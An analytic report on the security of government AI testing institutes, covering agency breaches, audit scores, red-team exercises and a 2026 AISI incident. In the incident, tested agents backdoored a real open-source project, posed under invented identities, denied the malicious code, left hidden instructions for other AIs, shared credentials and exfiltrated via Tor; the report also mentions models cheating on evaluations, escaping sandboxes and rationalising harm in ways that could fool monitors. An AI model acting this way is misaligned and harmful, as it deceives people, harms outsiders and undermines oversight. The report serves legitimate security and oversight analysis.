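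This is a serious possibility for an AI institute, because a small change to a test score could make a dangerous model look safe. Developers often have their own results for the same abilities and might notice the difference, but a developer whose model scored too high would have little reason to complain. The institute can protect itself cheaply by keeping a second copy of its raw results on a separate system and comparing the two copies before anyone relies on them.

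### Companies that stop sharing

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. On February 11, 2025, it learned that an administrative account was behaving unusually in its employees' mailboxes, and confirmed the next day that someone was using the account without permission. In April, the OCC (2025) notified Congress of a major incident. The hackers had read the email of more than 100 executives and other employees. They reportedly got in during June 2023, about 20 months before anyone noticed, and had access to more than 150,000 messages (Finextra).

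Some of the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances. They may also have included descriptions of the banks' cyber defences and assessments of their weaknesses, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks*. In mid-April the acting head of the OCC wrote in a draft letter to bank chief executives, obtained by Banking Dive, that he was still trying to establish what the hackers had seen.

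Two of the biggest banks, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon, stopped sending information to the OCC electronically after its email breach, according to unnamed sources in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). They were worried about risks to their own networks. A former OCC enforcement official called their decision a fundamental challenge to the agency's authority to examine banks (GRC Report, *OCC Email Breach Prompts JPMorgan & BNY Mellon to Curb Data Sharing*).

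That may overstate what the banks did. Both declined to comment, and the reports describe a pause in electronic sharing, not a refusal to cooperate. Banking Dive's source said JPMorgan was making sure it could communicate with its regulators safely. Examiners could presumably still have visited the banks or asked for paper. The case is good evidence that large companies will change how they share information after a breach, but weak evidence that they will withhold it.

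AI companies could go further than the banks, because their cooperation with testing institutes is voluntary. If an institute lost a company's secrets, the company could legally stop providing unreleased models. It could also nominally keep cooperating but offer less, such as only black-box access, or two days of testing instead of the expected week. Outsiders might never find out, since the terms are mostly confidential.

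Anthropic has already reacted much as the banks did. In 2026 it suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models until it trusted the arrangements again, though it was worried about models escaping rather than files being stolen.

Companies also have reasons to keep cooperating. Government testers have access to classified knowledge that companies lack, and a company that withdrew would annoy officials who might later regulate it or buy from it. A single modest leak would therefore probably not end the arrangement, but one that helped a competitor might, especially if the other companies withdrew at the same time.

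The EU AI Office is better placed because it can demand documents. But it could still end up knowing less than before, because a nervous company could answer a demand as narrowly as the law allowed and send a summary when a voluntary partner would have sent the full security plan.

### Large archives and short tests

These agencies held far more material than a testing institute does. OPM kept records on millions of people, some of whom had left government long before. EDGAR and the chemical-plant tool were online services for many companies, so they had many accounts and were connected to the internet. A testing institute deals with a handful of developers, sometimes for less than a week at a time. It can give each developer a separate way to deliver material and delete much of that material afterwards.

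The comparison fits AI regulators much better. A developer that updates its model several times a year will keep sending the AI Office new documents, and the office needs the old ones to check whether the company has kept its promises. After ten years the office could have an archive that resembles OPM's, with fewer files but a complete history of how each company protected its models. Keeping so much in one place adds a separate risk, even if each file is well protected.

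Email can also preserve the findings of a short test long after it ends. The OCC's examiners discussed their work by email, and the messages stayed in their mailboxes, forming a collection of banks' weaknesses that presumably no examiner had set out to build. The hackers read more than 100 accounts, roughly the number of people who work at AISI. An institute that deletes test files but keeps its staff's email indefinitely may still have the most useful parts of every test. Automatically deleting old messages would fix this at almost no cost, although public-records laws may limit how much the institute can delete.

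A small collection can also be harder to guard than a large one, because limits on outgoing data do little to protect a ten-page security plan. A single AI filing could be worth stealing, whereas the OPM hackers needed a huge number of records to work out who might be a spy.

### Regulators with better records

All five agencies are known for having been hacked, so as a group they make regulators look worse than they are. Their results also vary widely. CISA detected its intruder in three days and found no sign of theft, while the OCC apparently took about 20 months to detect its own.

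Agencies that guard nuclear or defence secrets would be the fairest comparison for an AI institute that handles dangerous knowledge. Their public records are hard to interpret, because an agency with no known breaches may have excellent security or may have classified the reports. The National Nuclear Security Administration is a partial example. The SharePoint attack reached some of its systems but should not have been able to reach the Top Secret environment where the agency tested Claude.

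Audits can also identify well-run regulators. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates chemicals and pollution, earned Level 4 out of 5 for the same year in which OPM got Level 2, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026). It reached Level 4 on 19 of 25 measures, though the auditors found deficiencies. This shows that a civilian regulator can run a security programme that auditors rate highly. But the score measures how well an agency manages its security, and an agency with a high score can still be breached.

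The CIA kept its background checks out of OPM's systems, which protected the contents of its officers' files. An AI regulator could copy this by storing its most sensitive filings separately from everything else. It would also need to make sure that gaps in its main archive did not reveal which companies or models those filings concerned.

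## Audits: how government bodies score against their own security rules

Unlike breach reports, audits also cover agencies where no one has found an intruder, and auditors often ask the same questions every year. They have given poor marks to most large US agencies, including the Commerce Department, and have criticised security across British departments and EU institutions. But they usually rate whole departments, of which an AI testing institute is a very small part.

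### How inspectors general score an agency

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires an independent evaluation of every US agency's security programme each year. The agency's inspector general does the evaluation or hires an outside auditor, and all evaluators use the same list of questions, called metrics. *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB) and the council of federal inspectors general (CIGIE), has 25 metrics in ten domains, such as incident response and security training.

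For each metric, the auditor places the agency at one of five maturity levels:

- **Level 1 (ad hoc):** staff deal with problems as they arise, without a settled policy.
- **Level 2 (defined):** the agency has written policies but does not follow them consistently.
- **Level 3 (consistently implemented):** the agency follows its policies but has little data on how well they work.
- **Level 4 (managed and measurable):** the agency collects that data and uses it to make changes.
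- **Level 5 (optimized):** good practice is routine, and the agency keeps updating it as threats change.

The OPM Office of the Inspector General says the overall score comes from weighted averages for the ten domains. An agency generally needs Level 4 to be rated "effective", so one that consistently follows all its own rules can still fail. These levels are unrelated to RAND's Security Levels.

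The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which holds confidential tax filings from companies and individuals, failed its cybersecurity evaluation for fiscal 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Rates IRS Cybersecurity Not Effective for FY 2026*, the agency scored 4.0 each for governing its security, responding to incidents and recovering from them, 3.0 each for identifying risks and detecting intruders, and 2.6 for protecting its systems. Six of the seven systems the auditors sampled had critical flaws that the IRS had not fixed within the permitted 30 days. The IRS also had 841 powerful automated accounts outside the system meant to control them.

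An AI regulator with the IRS's scores would handle a known theft well but would be worse at preventing or noticing one. Preventing and noticing theft matter more for a regulator, because it can't recall documents once someone has copied them. The IRS disputed the auditors' view of its monitoring. FedScoop's *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says* reports that the same auditors had recently found former employees who still had access to sensitive internal systems. A testing institute with high staff turnover could easily make the same mistake.

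### Results across the US government

According to *Cybersecurity* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, inspectors general rated security effective at only eight of the 23 largest civilian agencies for fiscal 2022. GAO had counted seven two years earlier. The 2022 figure appears to be the latest for this group. Inspectors general blamed problems including weak accountability among managers and gaps in standards and quality control.

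The results are much better when more agencies are counted. CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024) found that about 60% of agencies had effective programmes throughout those years. Its count includes agencies much smaller than GAO's 23, and small agencies have fewer systems to look after. RMA Associates' *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) Evaluation Report* (2025) rated one very small body, the Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council, effective for 2025.

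But small agencies can score poorly too. The Peace Corps was still at Level 2 in 2026, with weaknesses in nine of the ten domains, according to MeriTalk's *Peace Corps IG Finds Cyber Weaknesses in 9 of 10 Security Domains*. A testing institute is also small, but it probably depends on its parent department for email, networks and much of its security staff, so the results for large agencies are a better guide to the security of its ordinary office systems.

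Recent ratings of individual agencies are mixed. The health department failed in fiscal 2025 for the sixth year in a row, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General, while the EPA passed. The Small Business Administration reached Level 5 for incident response in 2026 but only Level 3 overall. MeriTalk's *SBA OIG Finds Cyber Risk Tracking Gaps; Agency Plans Fixes* reports that one of the five agency systems that auditors examined had no valid authorisation from January 2025 to March 2026.

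CISA ordered 102 civilian agencies to adopt safeguards for their cloud services, including stronger login checks, by June 20, 2025. ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements* reports that 88 of them missed the deadline. CISA can write such rules and report late agencies to the White House budget office, but it has no legal power to enforce them. The figure is a harsh measure, since an agency that finished a week late presumably counts the same as one that never started. It still suggests that a federal security rule is a poor guide to what an agency has installed.

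GAO also makes its own recommendations and tracks whether agencies carry them out. As of January 2022, about 880 (23%) of the roughly 3,800 cybersecurity recommendations it had made since 2010 were still outstanding, according to HS Today's *Cybersecurity Guidance for Inspectors General Needs Updating, GAO Says*. The total includes both urgent repairs and paperwork, however, and some of the recommendations were presumably only a few months old.

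Agencies were supposed to list their networked devices, such as cameras and building controls, by September 2024. In its newer work, GAO found that only seven of 22 agencies had met all the requirements for these lists two years later, as MeriTalk's *GAO* reported. An institute that runs dangerous tests in a secure room needs to know about every such device near that room.

### The Commerce Department and NIST

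The inspector general of the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, reported in early 2022 that the department's security programme had not matured in more than five years. Only 122 of the 256 systems reviewed had a consolidated plan for assessing their security, according to FCW's *IG report points to weaknesses in the Commerce Department's infosec program* (2022).

The next three years were no better. These are the maturity levels in Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025):

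| Function | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify (understand the risks) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Protect (use safeguards) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Detect (find possible attacks) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Respond (contain incidents) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Recover (restore systems) | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The inspector general explained that the department and its bureaus had largely failed to put security controls in place on their hundreds of systems. The department's security monitoring programme relied on incomplete or inaccurate data, and department leaders did not make the bureaus install a required security tool. Officials in the chief information officer's office said the office was 35% short of staff.

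In its March 2026 *Semiannual Report to Congress*, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General still did not consider the programme effective overall. It announced reviews for fiscal 2025 and 2026, but its 2024 rating appears to be the latest it has published.

The department also invites outside researchers to report flaws in its public-facing systems. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department's Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (2025) found that the programme left out some systems that were accessible from the internet and restricted the tools researchers could use. The department also fixed some of the reported flaws late or only partly. Intruders aren't bound by these restrictions, so the restrictions mostly kept the department from learning about flaws that intruders could still find.

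The findings on NIST in the inspector general's December 2025 report are mainly about buildings and financial management, not cybersecurity. NIST's facilities date back to the 1950s, and its laboratories have unreliable power and climate control. In 2020 part of a steam line exploded at its headquarters in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and the campus closed for three days. These facility problems would matter if CAISI wanted to keep a model offline on NIST's premises, because that takes a secure room with dependable power and cooling. CAISI could avoid the problem by using another agency's building.

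### Britain's critical systems

Britain has no annual score like the American one. GovAssure, the scheme for reviewing departments' critical systems, covered 72 systems in 35 departments in its first year, according to a summary of the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025). The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, based its main finding on the 58 systems that independent reviewers assessed in 2024.

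Those reviewers found significant gaps. The auditors described the resulting risk as "extremely high", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes*. Several basic controls were at low levels of maturity across departments, including asset management (knowing what equipment and software a department has), monitoring for intruders, and planning how to respond to them. A department that was weak in all three could lose a file without noticing, and might then struggle to work out which machine it had come from.

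Departments put forward the 58 systems themselves, so they are not a random sample of government computers, and they may be larger and older than anything AISI runs. AISI was founded in 2023, so its test environments are unlikely to be among the ageing "legacy" systems, at least 228 of them, that departments were using in March 2024. Departments had given 28% of those systems their worst risk rating, and the government did not know how vulnerable the 228 were to attack.

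AISI would find it harder to avoid the shortage of security staff. In 2023–24, one in three government cybersecurity posts was vacant or filled by a temporary worker, according to the National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. In several departments, more than half the posts were vacant. ITPro's *NAO warns that UK government doesn't know how vulnerable its IT systems* reported that 70% of the specialist security architects in post, who design a system's defences, were temporary. Departments blamed their pay and the civil service's hiring process. When temporary architects leave, they take their knowledge of a system's weak points with them.

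Auditors concluded that the government would miss its own target of significantly hardening its critical functions against attack by 2025, according to Trendall (2025) in *Government must address cyber security staffing shortage, NAO warns*.

### EU institutions and the 2023 regulation

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending and administration, reviewed the EU's own organizations in *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2022). It concluded that their preparedness was, overall, not in proportion to the threats, although some were much better prepared than others. Significant incidents had risen more than tenfold between 2018 and 2021, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors points to EU institutions' lack of preparedness*, though part of that rise could reflect better detection.

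The uneven preparation matters more because the institutions' systems are closely connected. The European Court of Auditors warned in *EU bodies must step up their cybersecurity preparedness* (2022) that a weakness in one body could expose others. The Commission's cloud breach in 2026, for example, also exposed other EU bodies' data. The AI Office could likewise lose material through a breach in a part of the EU that has nothing to do with AI.

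The auditors recommended binding rules and more resources for CERT-EU. The EU adopted binding rules in Regulation 2023/2841, which took effect in January 2024. Each EU body must now have a formal framework for managing cyber risks and assess the maturity of its security at least every two years. It must also send CERT-EU an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. A new board with members from across the institutions monitors compliance.

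Before the regulation, an EU body with weak security could largely set its own pace, but it now has deadlines and a board that can issue it a warning. The regulation does not require bodies to publish their assessments, so companies that file documents with the AI Office cannot use those assessments to judge whether their documents are safe. They cannot rely on the Court's review instead, because it predates the AI Office by about two years.

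### What a department's score says about an AI institute

None of these audits scores AISI, CAISI or the AI Office separately. An unpublished review may exist, or a public one that has attracted little attention. For now, the closest figures are for the departments and institutions they belong to.

A department's average rating can hide both strong systems and weak controls. CAISI could run its most sensitive tests on a well-built isolated network, but that network would hardly change the rating of a department with hundreds of other systems. Auditors test only a sample of systems, so they might never examine it. The EPA Office of Inspector General found deficiencies in data loss prevention, the tools that keep files from leaving the network, at an agency it had rated Level 4. Those tools would be among the most important controls for a regulator holding AI companies' security plans.

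A foreign intelligence service could still break into an agency that passes its audit. The 30-day rule that the IRS broke lets an agency leave a critical flaw open for 29 days, and capable attackers often need much less time than that. In 2025, the SharePoint attackers exploited flaws before a complete fix existed. The two Commerce breaches would probably have happened at a highly rated agency too, because the attackers came in through trusted suppliers.

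The ratings are fairly rough. GAO complained in 2022 that inspectors general applied unclear guidance inconsistently, and that rating agencies only as "effective" or "not effective" hid large differences between them. When the Department of Veterans Affairs failed its 2025 audit, it replied that the auditors had captured "a snapshot in time" and overlooked protections it already had, according to FedScoop's *VA fails watchdog FISMA audit on IT security, but agency disagrees*. A difference of one level between two agencies therefore means little, but Commerce's three years of 2s and 3s are harder to attribute to rough scoring.

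Poor government scores don't show that AI companies would do better. No AI company publishes a yearly outside rating of its security on a common scale, and SaferAI graded only their written policies. If inspectors general examined the companies as they examine agencies, they might find the same late fixes and forgotten accounts.

Inspectors general can audit a single office. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the National Security Division's Information Security Management Program* (2026) found weaknesses in three of the ten domains. The inspector general had last audited that division's compliance five fiscal years earlier. In January 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published an evaluation of how one bureau, the International Trade Administration, detects and responds to intrusions. The Commerce inspector general could also audit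 CAISI, publish the ratings, and withhold the details of any weaknesses so that attackers can't use them.

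## Security tests of government systems, and the 2026 incident at the UK institute

A red-team exercise, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, tests whether a department's staff would notice a skilled intruder. An audit can confirm that the department monitors its network without establishing this. Governments rarely publish the results of these exercises, but CISA has described one against a US federal agency, and AISI has described an attack on a copy of its own research platform. Less than three weeks after AISI published its results, AI models it was testing attacked strangers on the internet. The incident was also an unplanned test of AISI's monitoring.

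### Five months inside a federal agency

In early 2023 a CISA team broke into a civilian federal agency under a programme called SILENTSHIELD, without warning the agency's defenders. The team imitated a foreign state's hackers and tried to stay hidden, partly to measure how long real hackers could go undetected. Afterwards it showed the defenders what it had done and helped them improve. CISA described the exercise in a July 2024 advisory without naming the agency.

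The team got in through a web server with a known, unrepaired flaw. CISA promptly told its contacts at the agency about the flaw, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the fix. The team soon controlled the part of the network around that server. It had no passwords to move from there to the agency's Windows computers, so it got into those separately by sending employees deceptive emails. It then found unprotected administrator credentials, which gave it control of the whole Windows network. From there it entered the network of an outside organisation that the agency trusted.

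The defenders did not notice the team during this first phase, which lasted about five months. CISA found that the agency collected and kept its logs poorly, and that slow procedures and scattered teams hindered its defenders. The agency also looked mainly for signs of attacks that others had already documented, so the team could avoid detection by doing something slightly different. CISA recommended that defenders learn what normal activity looks like and treat everything else as suspicious.

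This advice should suit a small organisation, where a few dozen people do fairly predictable work. But a testing institute runs AI models that scan networks and try to break into systems all day, so its normal activity looks like an attack. A real intruder could hide in that traffic unless the institute keeps its hacking tests well separated from everything else.

The agency's defences did stop the team from using the first part of the network, which it fully controlled, to reach the second. An institute could protect its store of dangerous transcripts in the same way by giving it passwords that work nowhere else.

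The exercise covered only one agency, so the five-month figure can't be used to estimate how long an intruder would go undetected at CAISI or the EU AI Office. It is consistent with the SolarWinds case, in which intruders spent months in some agencies' systems before being discovered.

### AISI attacks a copy of its own platform

AISI's researchers work on a platform the institute built on Amazon's cloud. For two weeks, AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams used several frontier models to look for flaws in a staging version of the platform, a separate copy where programmers try out changes. The copy had the same defences as the production system that researchers use, but it held no real data. AISI published the results in July 2026 in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*.

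The teams assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine, a simulated computer on a shared server. The attacker aimed to gain powers a researcher should not have, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. This assumption was sensible, since the second intruder at OPM needed only a contractor's password, but the exercise did not test whether an outsider could get a researcher's access.

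AISI tried three methods. In the first, a commercial coding agent read the platform's private source code and reported anything that looked unsafe. This method took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports marked "high" or "critical", but many of them were exaggerated or described flaws that nobody could exploit. Some of the supposed flaws were deliberate compromises, and the engineers had already dealt with others elsewhere in the code. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the real problems from the rest, so this method took the most staff time.

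In the second method, a model worked alone inside the staging copy, with instructions to access information a researcher should not be able to read. In the third, a security researcher directed the model, approved each action before it ran, and investigated the most promising leads by hand.

Both methods found the same serious flaw in how the platform kept users apart. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other users' work and data without any of them clicking on anything. AISI's engineers could follow the attack path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in usage fees. Fees for the whole project came to less than £1,000, not counting staff time.

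The flaws that the exercise uncovered also existed in the production system, and AISI has fixed them. AISI did not report whether anyone had exploited them before.

The result also matters for compartmentalisation, because rules about who may see which files protect very little if the software does not enforce them. While the five-step path existed, a thief with one researcher's password might have been able to reach colleagues' files too, even if AISI had assigned each company's files to different staff.

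The price is less alarming than it looks, because a criminal would also need the initial access, a model with strong hacking skills and a way around its safeguards, and would risk setting off an alarm at each step. AISI's model had permission to attack, and people who knew the platform had prepared the test. But at that price, lack of money will not stop many attackers, and other institutes can afford the same check. Every model AISI tried found something worth fixing, so those institutes would not need access to a restricted model.

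A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud and runs a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of it, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other identities. Both systems worked the same way in production, so an intruder who moved more slowly and quietly than the models might have escaped notice there.

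This test was less demanding than CISA's. AISI's own staff ran it over two weeks rather than months, and it didn't require anyone to detect an unannounced attacker. It was good at finding flaws but couldn't show how long an intruder could stay undetected in AISI's systems. The institute plans to repeat it as models improve. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which helps British departments respond to attacks, has published a similar study it did with AISI.

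### What an agent can learn about its tester

AISI had already looked at a less obvious kind of leak, in which an AI agent works out information about the institute testing it. In April 2026 it put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox (a computing environment meant to isolate a program) on its research platform. AISI had taken some precautions to keep the agent from learning where it was. According to AISI's blog summary, the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

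The agent did not have to break out to do any of this. But an operator's name and a record of the institute's recent work would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach. An agent that can find this information and has internet access can pass it on, even without harmful intent.

### July 25 to 28, 2026

AISI measures AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. An agent gets a task, such as finding protected data, and works on it alone over many steps. In late July the institute was comparing a new range with an existing one in 122 runs with seven models. It had turned off the AI companies' filters against hacking, and it let the agents use the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

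In 10 of the runs, agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, counts 19 such actions. They were spread very unevenly across the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

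About one in five Mythos 5 runs therefore went wrong, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are not reliable for either model. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions, and The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI has not shown that it tested the models under the same conditions.

That agent's main effort lasted 34 hours. While searching the internet for anything related to its task, it found a real software project whose name matched a word used in the range, and it wrongly concluded that the project was connected to the test. It planned to hide malicious code in the project's software so that an automatic update might carry it onto a machine inside the range.

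The agent researched the project's maintainers and submitted the code alongside a genuine repair. It invented several identities, one of which posed as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and replaced the code with a new version. It also sent messages and files to real people, and left hidden instructions for other AI systems that might read them. The maintainer rejected the code, which could otherwise have affected anyone who later downloaded the software.

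Other agents connected their attack tools to the internet through public services, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. One Mythos 5 agent publicly posted its own account's login details so that other agents on the same task could use them, and some did. AISI had kept the runs apart on its own machines, but the agents could still cooperate through a public website.

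The institute has found no resulting harm. Its technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, says this is true "to the best of our knowledge".

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the incident was not a sandbox escape. AISI says no agent tried to break out or attack its other systems, and it does not describe any theft of a laboratory's secrets. The incident was also very different from the breaches at other agencies because the danger was to those outside the institute.

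Some of the institute's own information may have leaked. Agents left public messages for others working on the same challenge, which could reveal what a secret test contains. AISI and GitHub, the website that hosts the project, later removed what the agents had left there.

### How the institute noticed

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testing team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had declared an incident, stopped the tests, cut off its staff's access to the most capable models and isolated the affected machines.

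The response to the alert was quick, but the alert itself came late, as the agents had begun acting outside their task on July 25. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, and the team learned of the actions in other runs only when it reviewed the records. Tor is also conspicuous on a government network, and a human spy would probably have chosen something less noticeable.

A delay of up to three days is far shorter than the five months at the agency CISA tested or the roughly 20 months at the bank regulator OCC. But it is not good evidence of AISI's usual dwell time, because the agent was trying to hide from the people who ran the software project and was not trying very hard to hide from AISI.

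### Why it happened

AISI thinks the agent was simply trying to finish its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going beyond it. But agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so the mistake cannot be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the agents not to attack outsiders or deceive people, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions.

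The institute had once decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk, and it also admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models became better at hacking. The cyber ranges, where the models were most dangerous, were its only type of test without detailed limits on network access.

AISI had several warnings before the incident. On July 7 it reported that its basic alerting had missed an AI agent's attack on the staging platform. On July 21 it reported finding models cheating in every one of its hacking evaluations. At about the same time, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, asks why AISI was running tests with internet access and weak live monitoring four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The question is fair because AISI had enough time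 to pause the tests, even if four days was short for rebuilding the test environment.

### The changes of October 2026

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. It searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, iTnews reported, and said it would work with METR on an independent review. A column in the trade publication SC Media, *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, argues that a tester should always be able to tell a client whether a fault discovered months later affected that client's tests. AISI could at least attempt this because it had kept its records. Keeping them also creates a security risk, because transcripts of models attempting dangerous things are valuable to hackers.

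On October 1 the institute announced that it had completed a first phase of repairs and could resume most of its evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute has made the three changes it promised in August. Staff must now justify granting internet access instead of allowing it by default. The institute monitors tests as they run, to flag or block any agent that goes beyond its task. It has also changed how it designs tests and their environments, including by checking that an agent can solve the task in the intended way. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

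These changes are mainly meant to keep models from reaching outsiders, but some also protect the institute's files. Tighter network limits would hinder a thief trying to copy transcripts from a test machine, and the live monitoring might detect the attempt. Neither would help if someone stole a researcher's password and read files through the normal software, which is the threat the July exercise dealt with.

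The pause also shows that better security can limit testing. For about two months, the British government could not run its most dangerous hacking tests in the usual way, and in that time OpenAI released its first model with a "Critical" rating for hacking. AISI continued some of its work, and on September 28 it reported that in simulations this model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. A simulated internet is safer than the real one, but it takes work to build, and an agent may realise that it is not real.

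In September there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The incident might also have damaged the laboratories' trust in AISI, but the article does not connect it with the request. A simpler explanation is that the US government was already restricting access to models before the incident, having placed temporary export controls on Mythos 5 in June. By October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

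### The model under test as a threat to its tester

In the July incident, the agents attacked other people's software in an attempt to complete their task, but they did not attack the institute. A later model might attack the institute for a similar reason, even without hostility. Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had taken benchmark answers from Hugging Face, The Indian Express reported. A testing institute keeps the answers to its own tests, so a model trying to get a high score has an obvious reason to look there.

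AISI has shown in separate cases that agents have much of what such an attack would require. OpenClaw worked out where it was and who was running it. In the cloud exercise, a model that started with a researcher's access reached other people's data. In the July incident, a model deceived strangers for more than a day without anyone asking it to. An agent under test would still have to escape its sandbox and get into something like a researcher's account. AISI has seen no agent do this on its systems, and it has closed the attack path found in the cloud exercise. But OpenAI's agents did escape a sealed environment, and in March AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures how well agents can escape sandboxes.

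Better-behaved models would make this less of a problem. AISI and Anthropic each investigated why Mythos 5 acted as it did, and published their findings on October 23. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and ran the model in it repeatedly (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people.

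The original records contain the same contradiction. Obsolete reports that the agent first ruled out one method because harming real people was "completely off the table", but later concluded that the website and the consequences were real, and carried on.

Anthropic restarted models from one point in the original transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these reruns, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Järviniemi and colleagues agree that the problem is especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in models from other companies. An institute can't test only well-behaved models, because part of its job is to find the ones that misbehave.

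Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications in a model's reasoning could make live monitoring harder. A monitor may read a calm statement that everyone involved is simulated and conclude that nothing is wrong. Limits on network access avoid this weakness because they block a connection regardless of the model's reasoning about it. The institute accepts in its own summary of the investigation, AISI (2026), that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

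### Weak security or good practice

A critic could use AISI's own publications to make a strong case against its security. AISI tests the world's most capable hacking models, yet it had a flaw that let one user read another's data, and its alerting system missed an AI agent exploiting that flaw. It then gave such models internet access without monitoring them live. The supply-chain attack failed because a member of the public and a volunteer programmer were careful, and AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow.

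Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was kinder, telling The Indian Express that "AISI caught it and stopped it quickly." That is true of the hour after the alert but ignores the days before it. A better defence is that the institute looked for flaws in its own platform before anyone forced it to, fixed them and told the public. It also published a 35-page technical report within about a week of discovering the July incident. Obsolete, which criticised the weak monitoring, called the report "admirably thorough" and preferred it to OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack. The legal news service Out-Law notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise the companies' models. That is hard to believe of AISI, which had nothing to sell and was admitting to mistakes.

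Both accounts are accurate. The exercise and the incident are good evidence that AISI learns from its failures and that its staff are honest about them, but not that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service. Despite AISI's links to British intelligence, its research platform in the summer of 2026 had the sort of faults one would expect at a fast-growing technology company.

The security exercise matters more for protecting laboratories' secrets than the incident that made the news, which put outsiders at risk. The exercise uncovered a five-step path that could have led a thief to several researchers' files. AISI has closed that path, but a two-week search with a small budget is unlikely to have found every flaw, and AISI expects that spending more on the models would reveal others.

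### Whether the laboratories publish such tests

No frontier laboratory appears to have published comparable results from a test of its own defences, including where the attacker started, what they reached and which alarms failed. RAND calls for such tests at SL3, and the laboratories may well run them privately.

The closest public examples are attacks on AI companies' monitors, which are meant to catch a misbehaving model inside the company. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitors. AISI's red team has also attacked the monitors of frontier AI companies, and AISI published some early lessons in July 2026. These attacks show whether a model could act undetected, but provide little evidence about whether a criminal could copy its weights.

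In August OpenAI published a technical report on what went wrong in the Hugging Face attack, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's version contains almost none of the models' actual reasoning, while METR's does. These reports explain a failure that was already known. A red-team report is more useful for comparing organisations because it can reveal failures that have not yet caused an incident.

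AISI and the laboratories look about equally fallible at containing models after that summer's incidents, and there is public evidence about both. SC Media notes that two of the organisations Claude models had broken into did not notice until Anthropic told them. Outsiders cannot compare how well AISI and the laboratories prevent theft, because only AISI has shown its results.

The companies have a reasonable excuse for not publishing their results, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers. But AISI published its results after fixing the flaws and left out the technical details, and CISA published without naming the agency it had broken into. A company could do much the same, or give its full results to a regulator in confidence. The regulator would then hold tested instructions for breaking into the company, which would be one of the most useful documents an attacker could steal.

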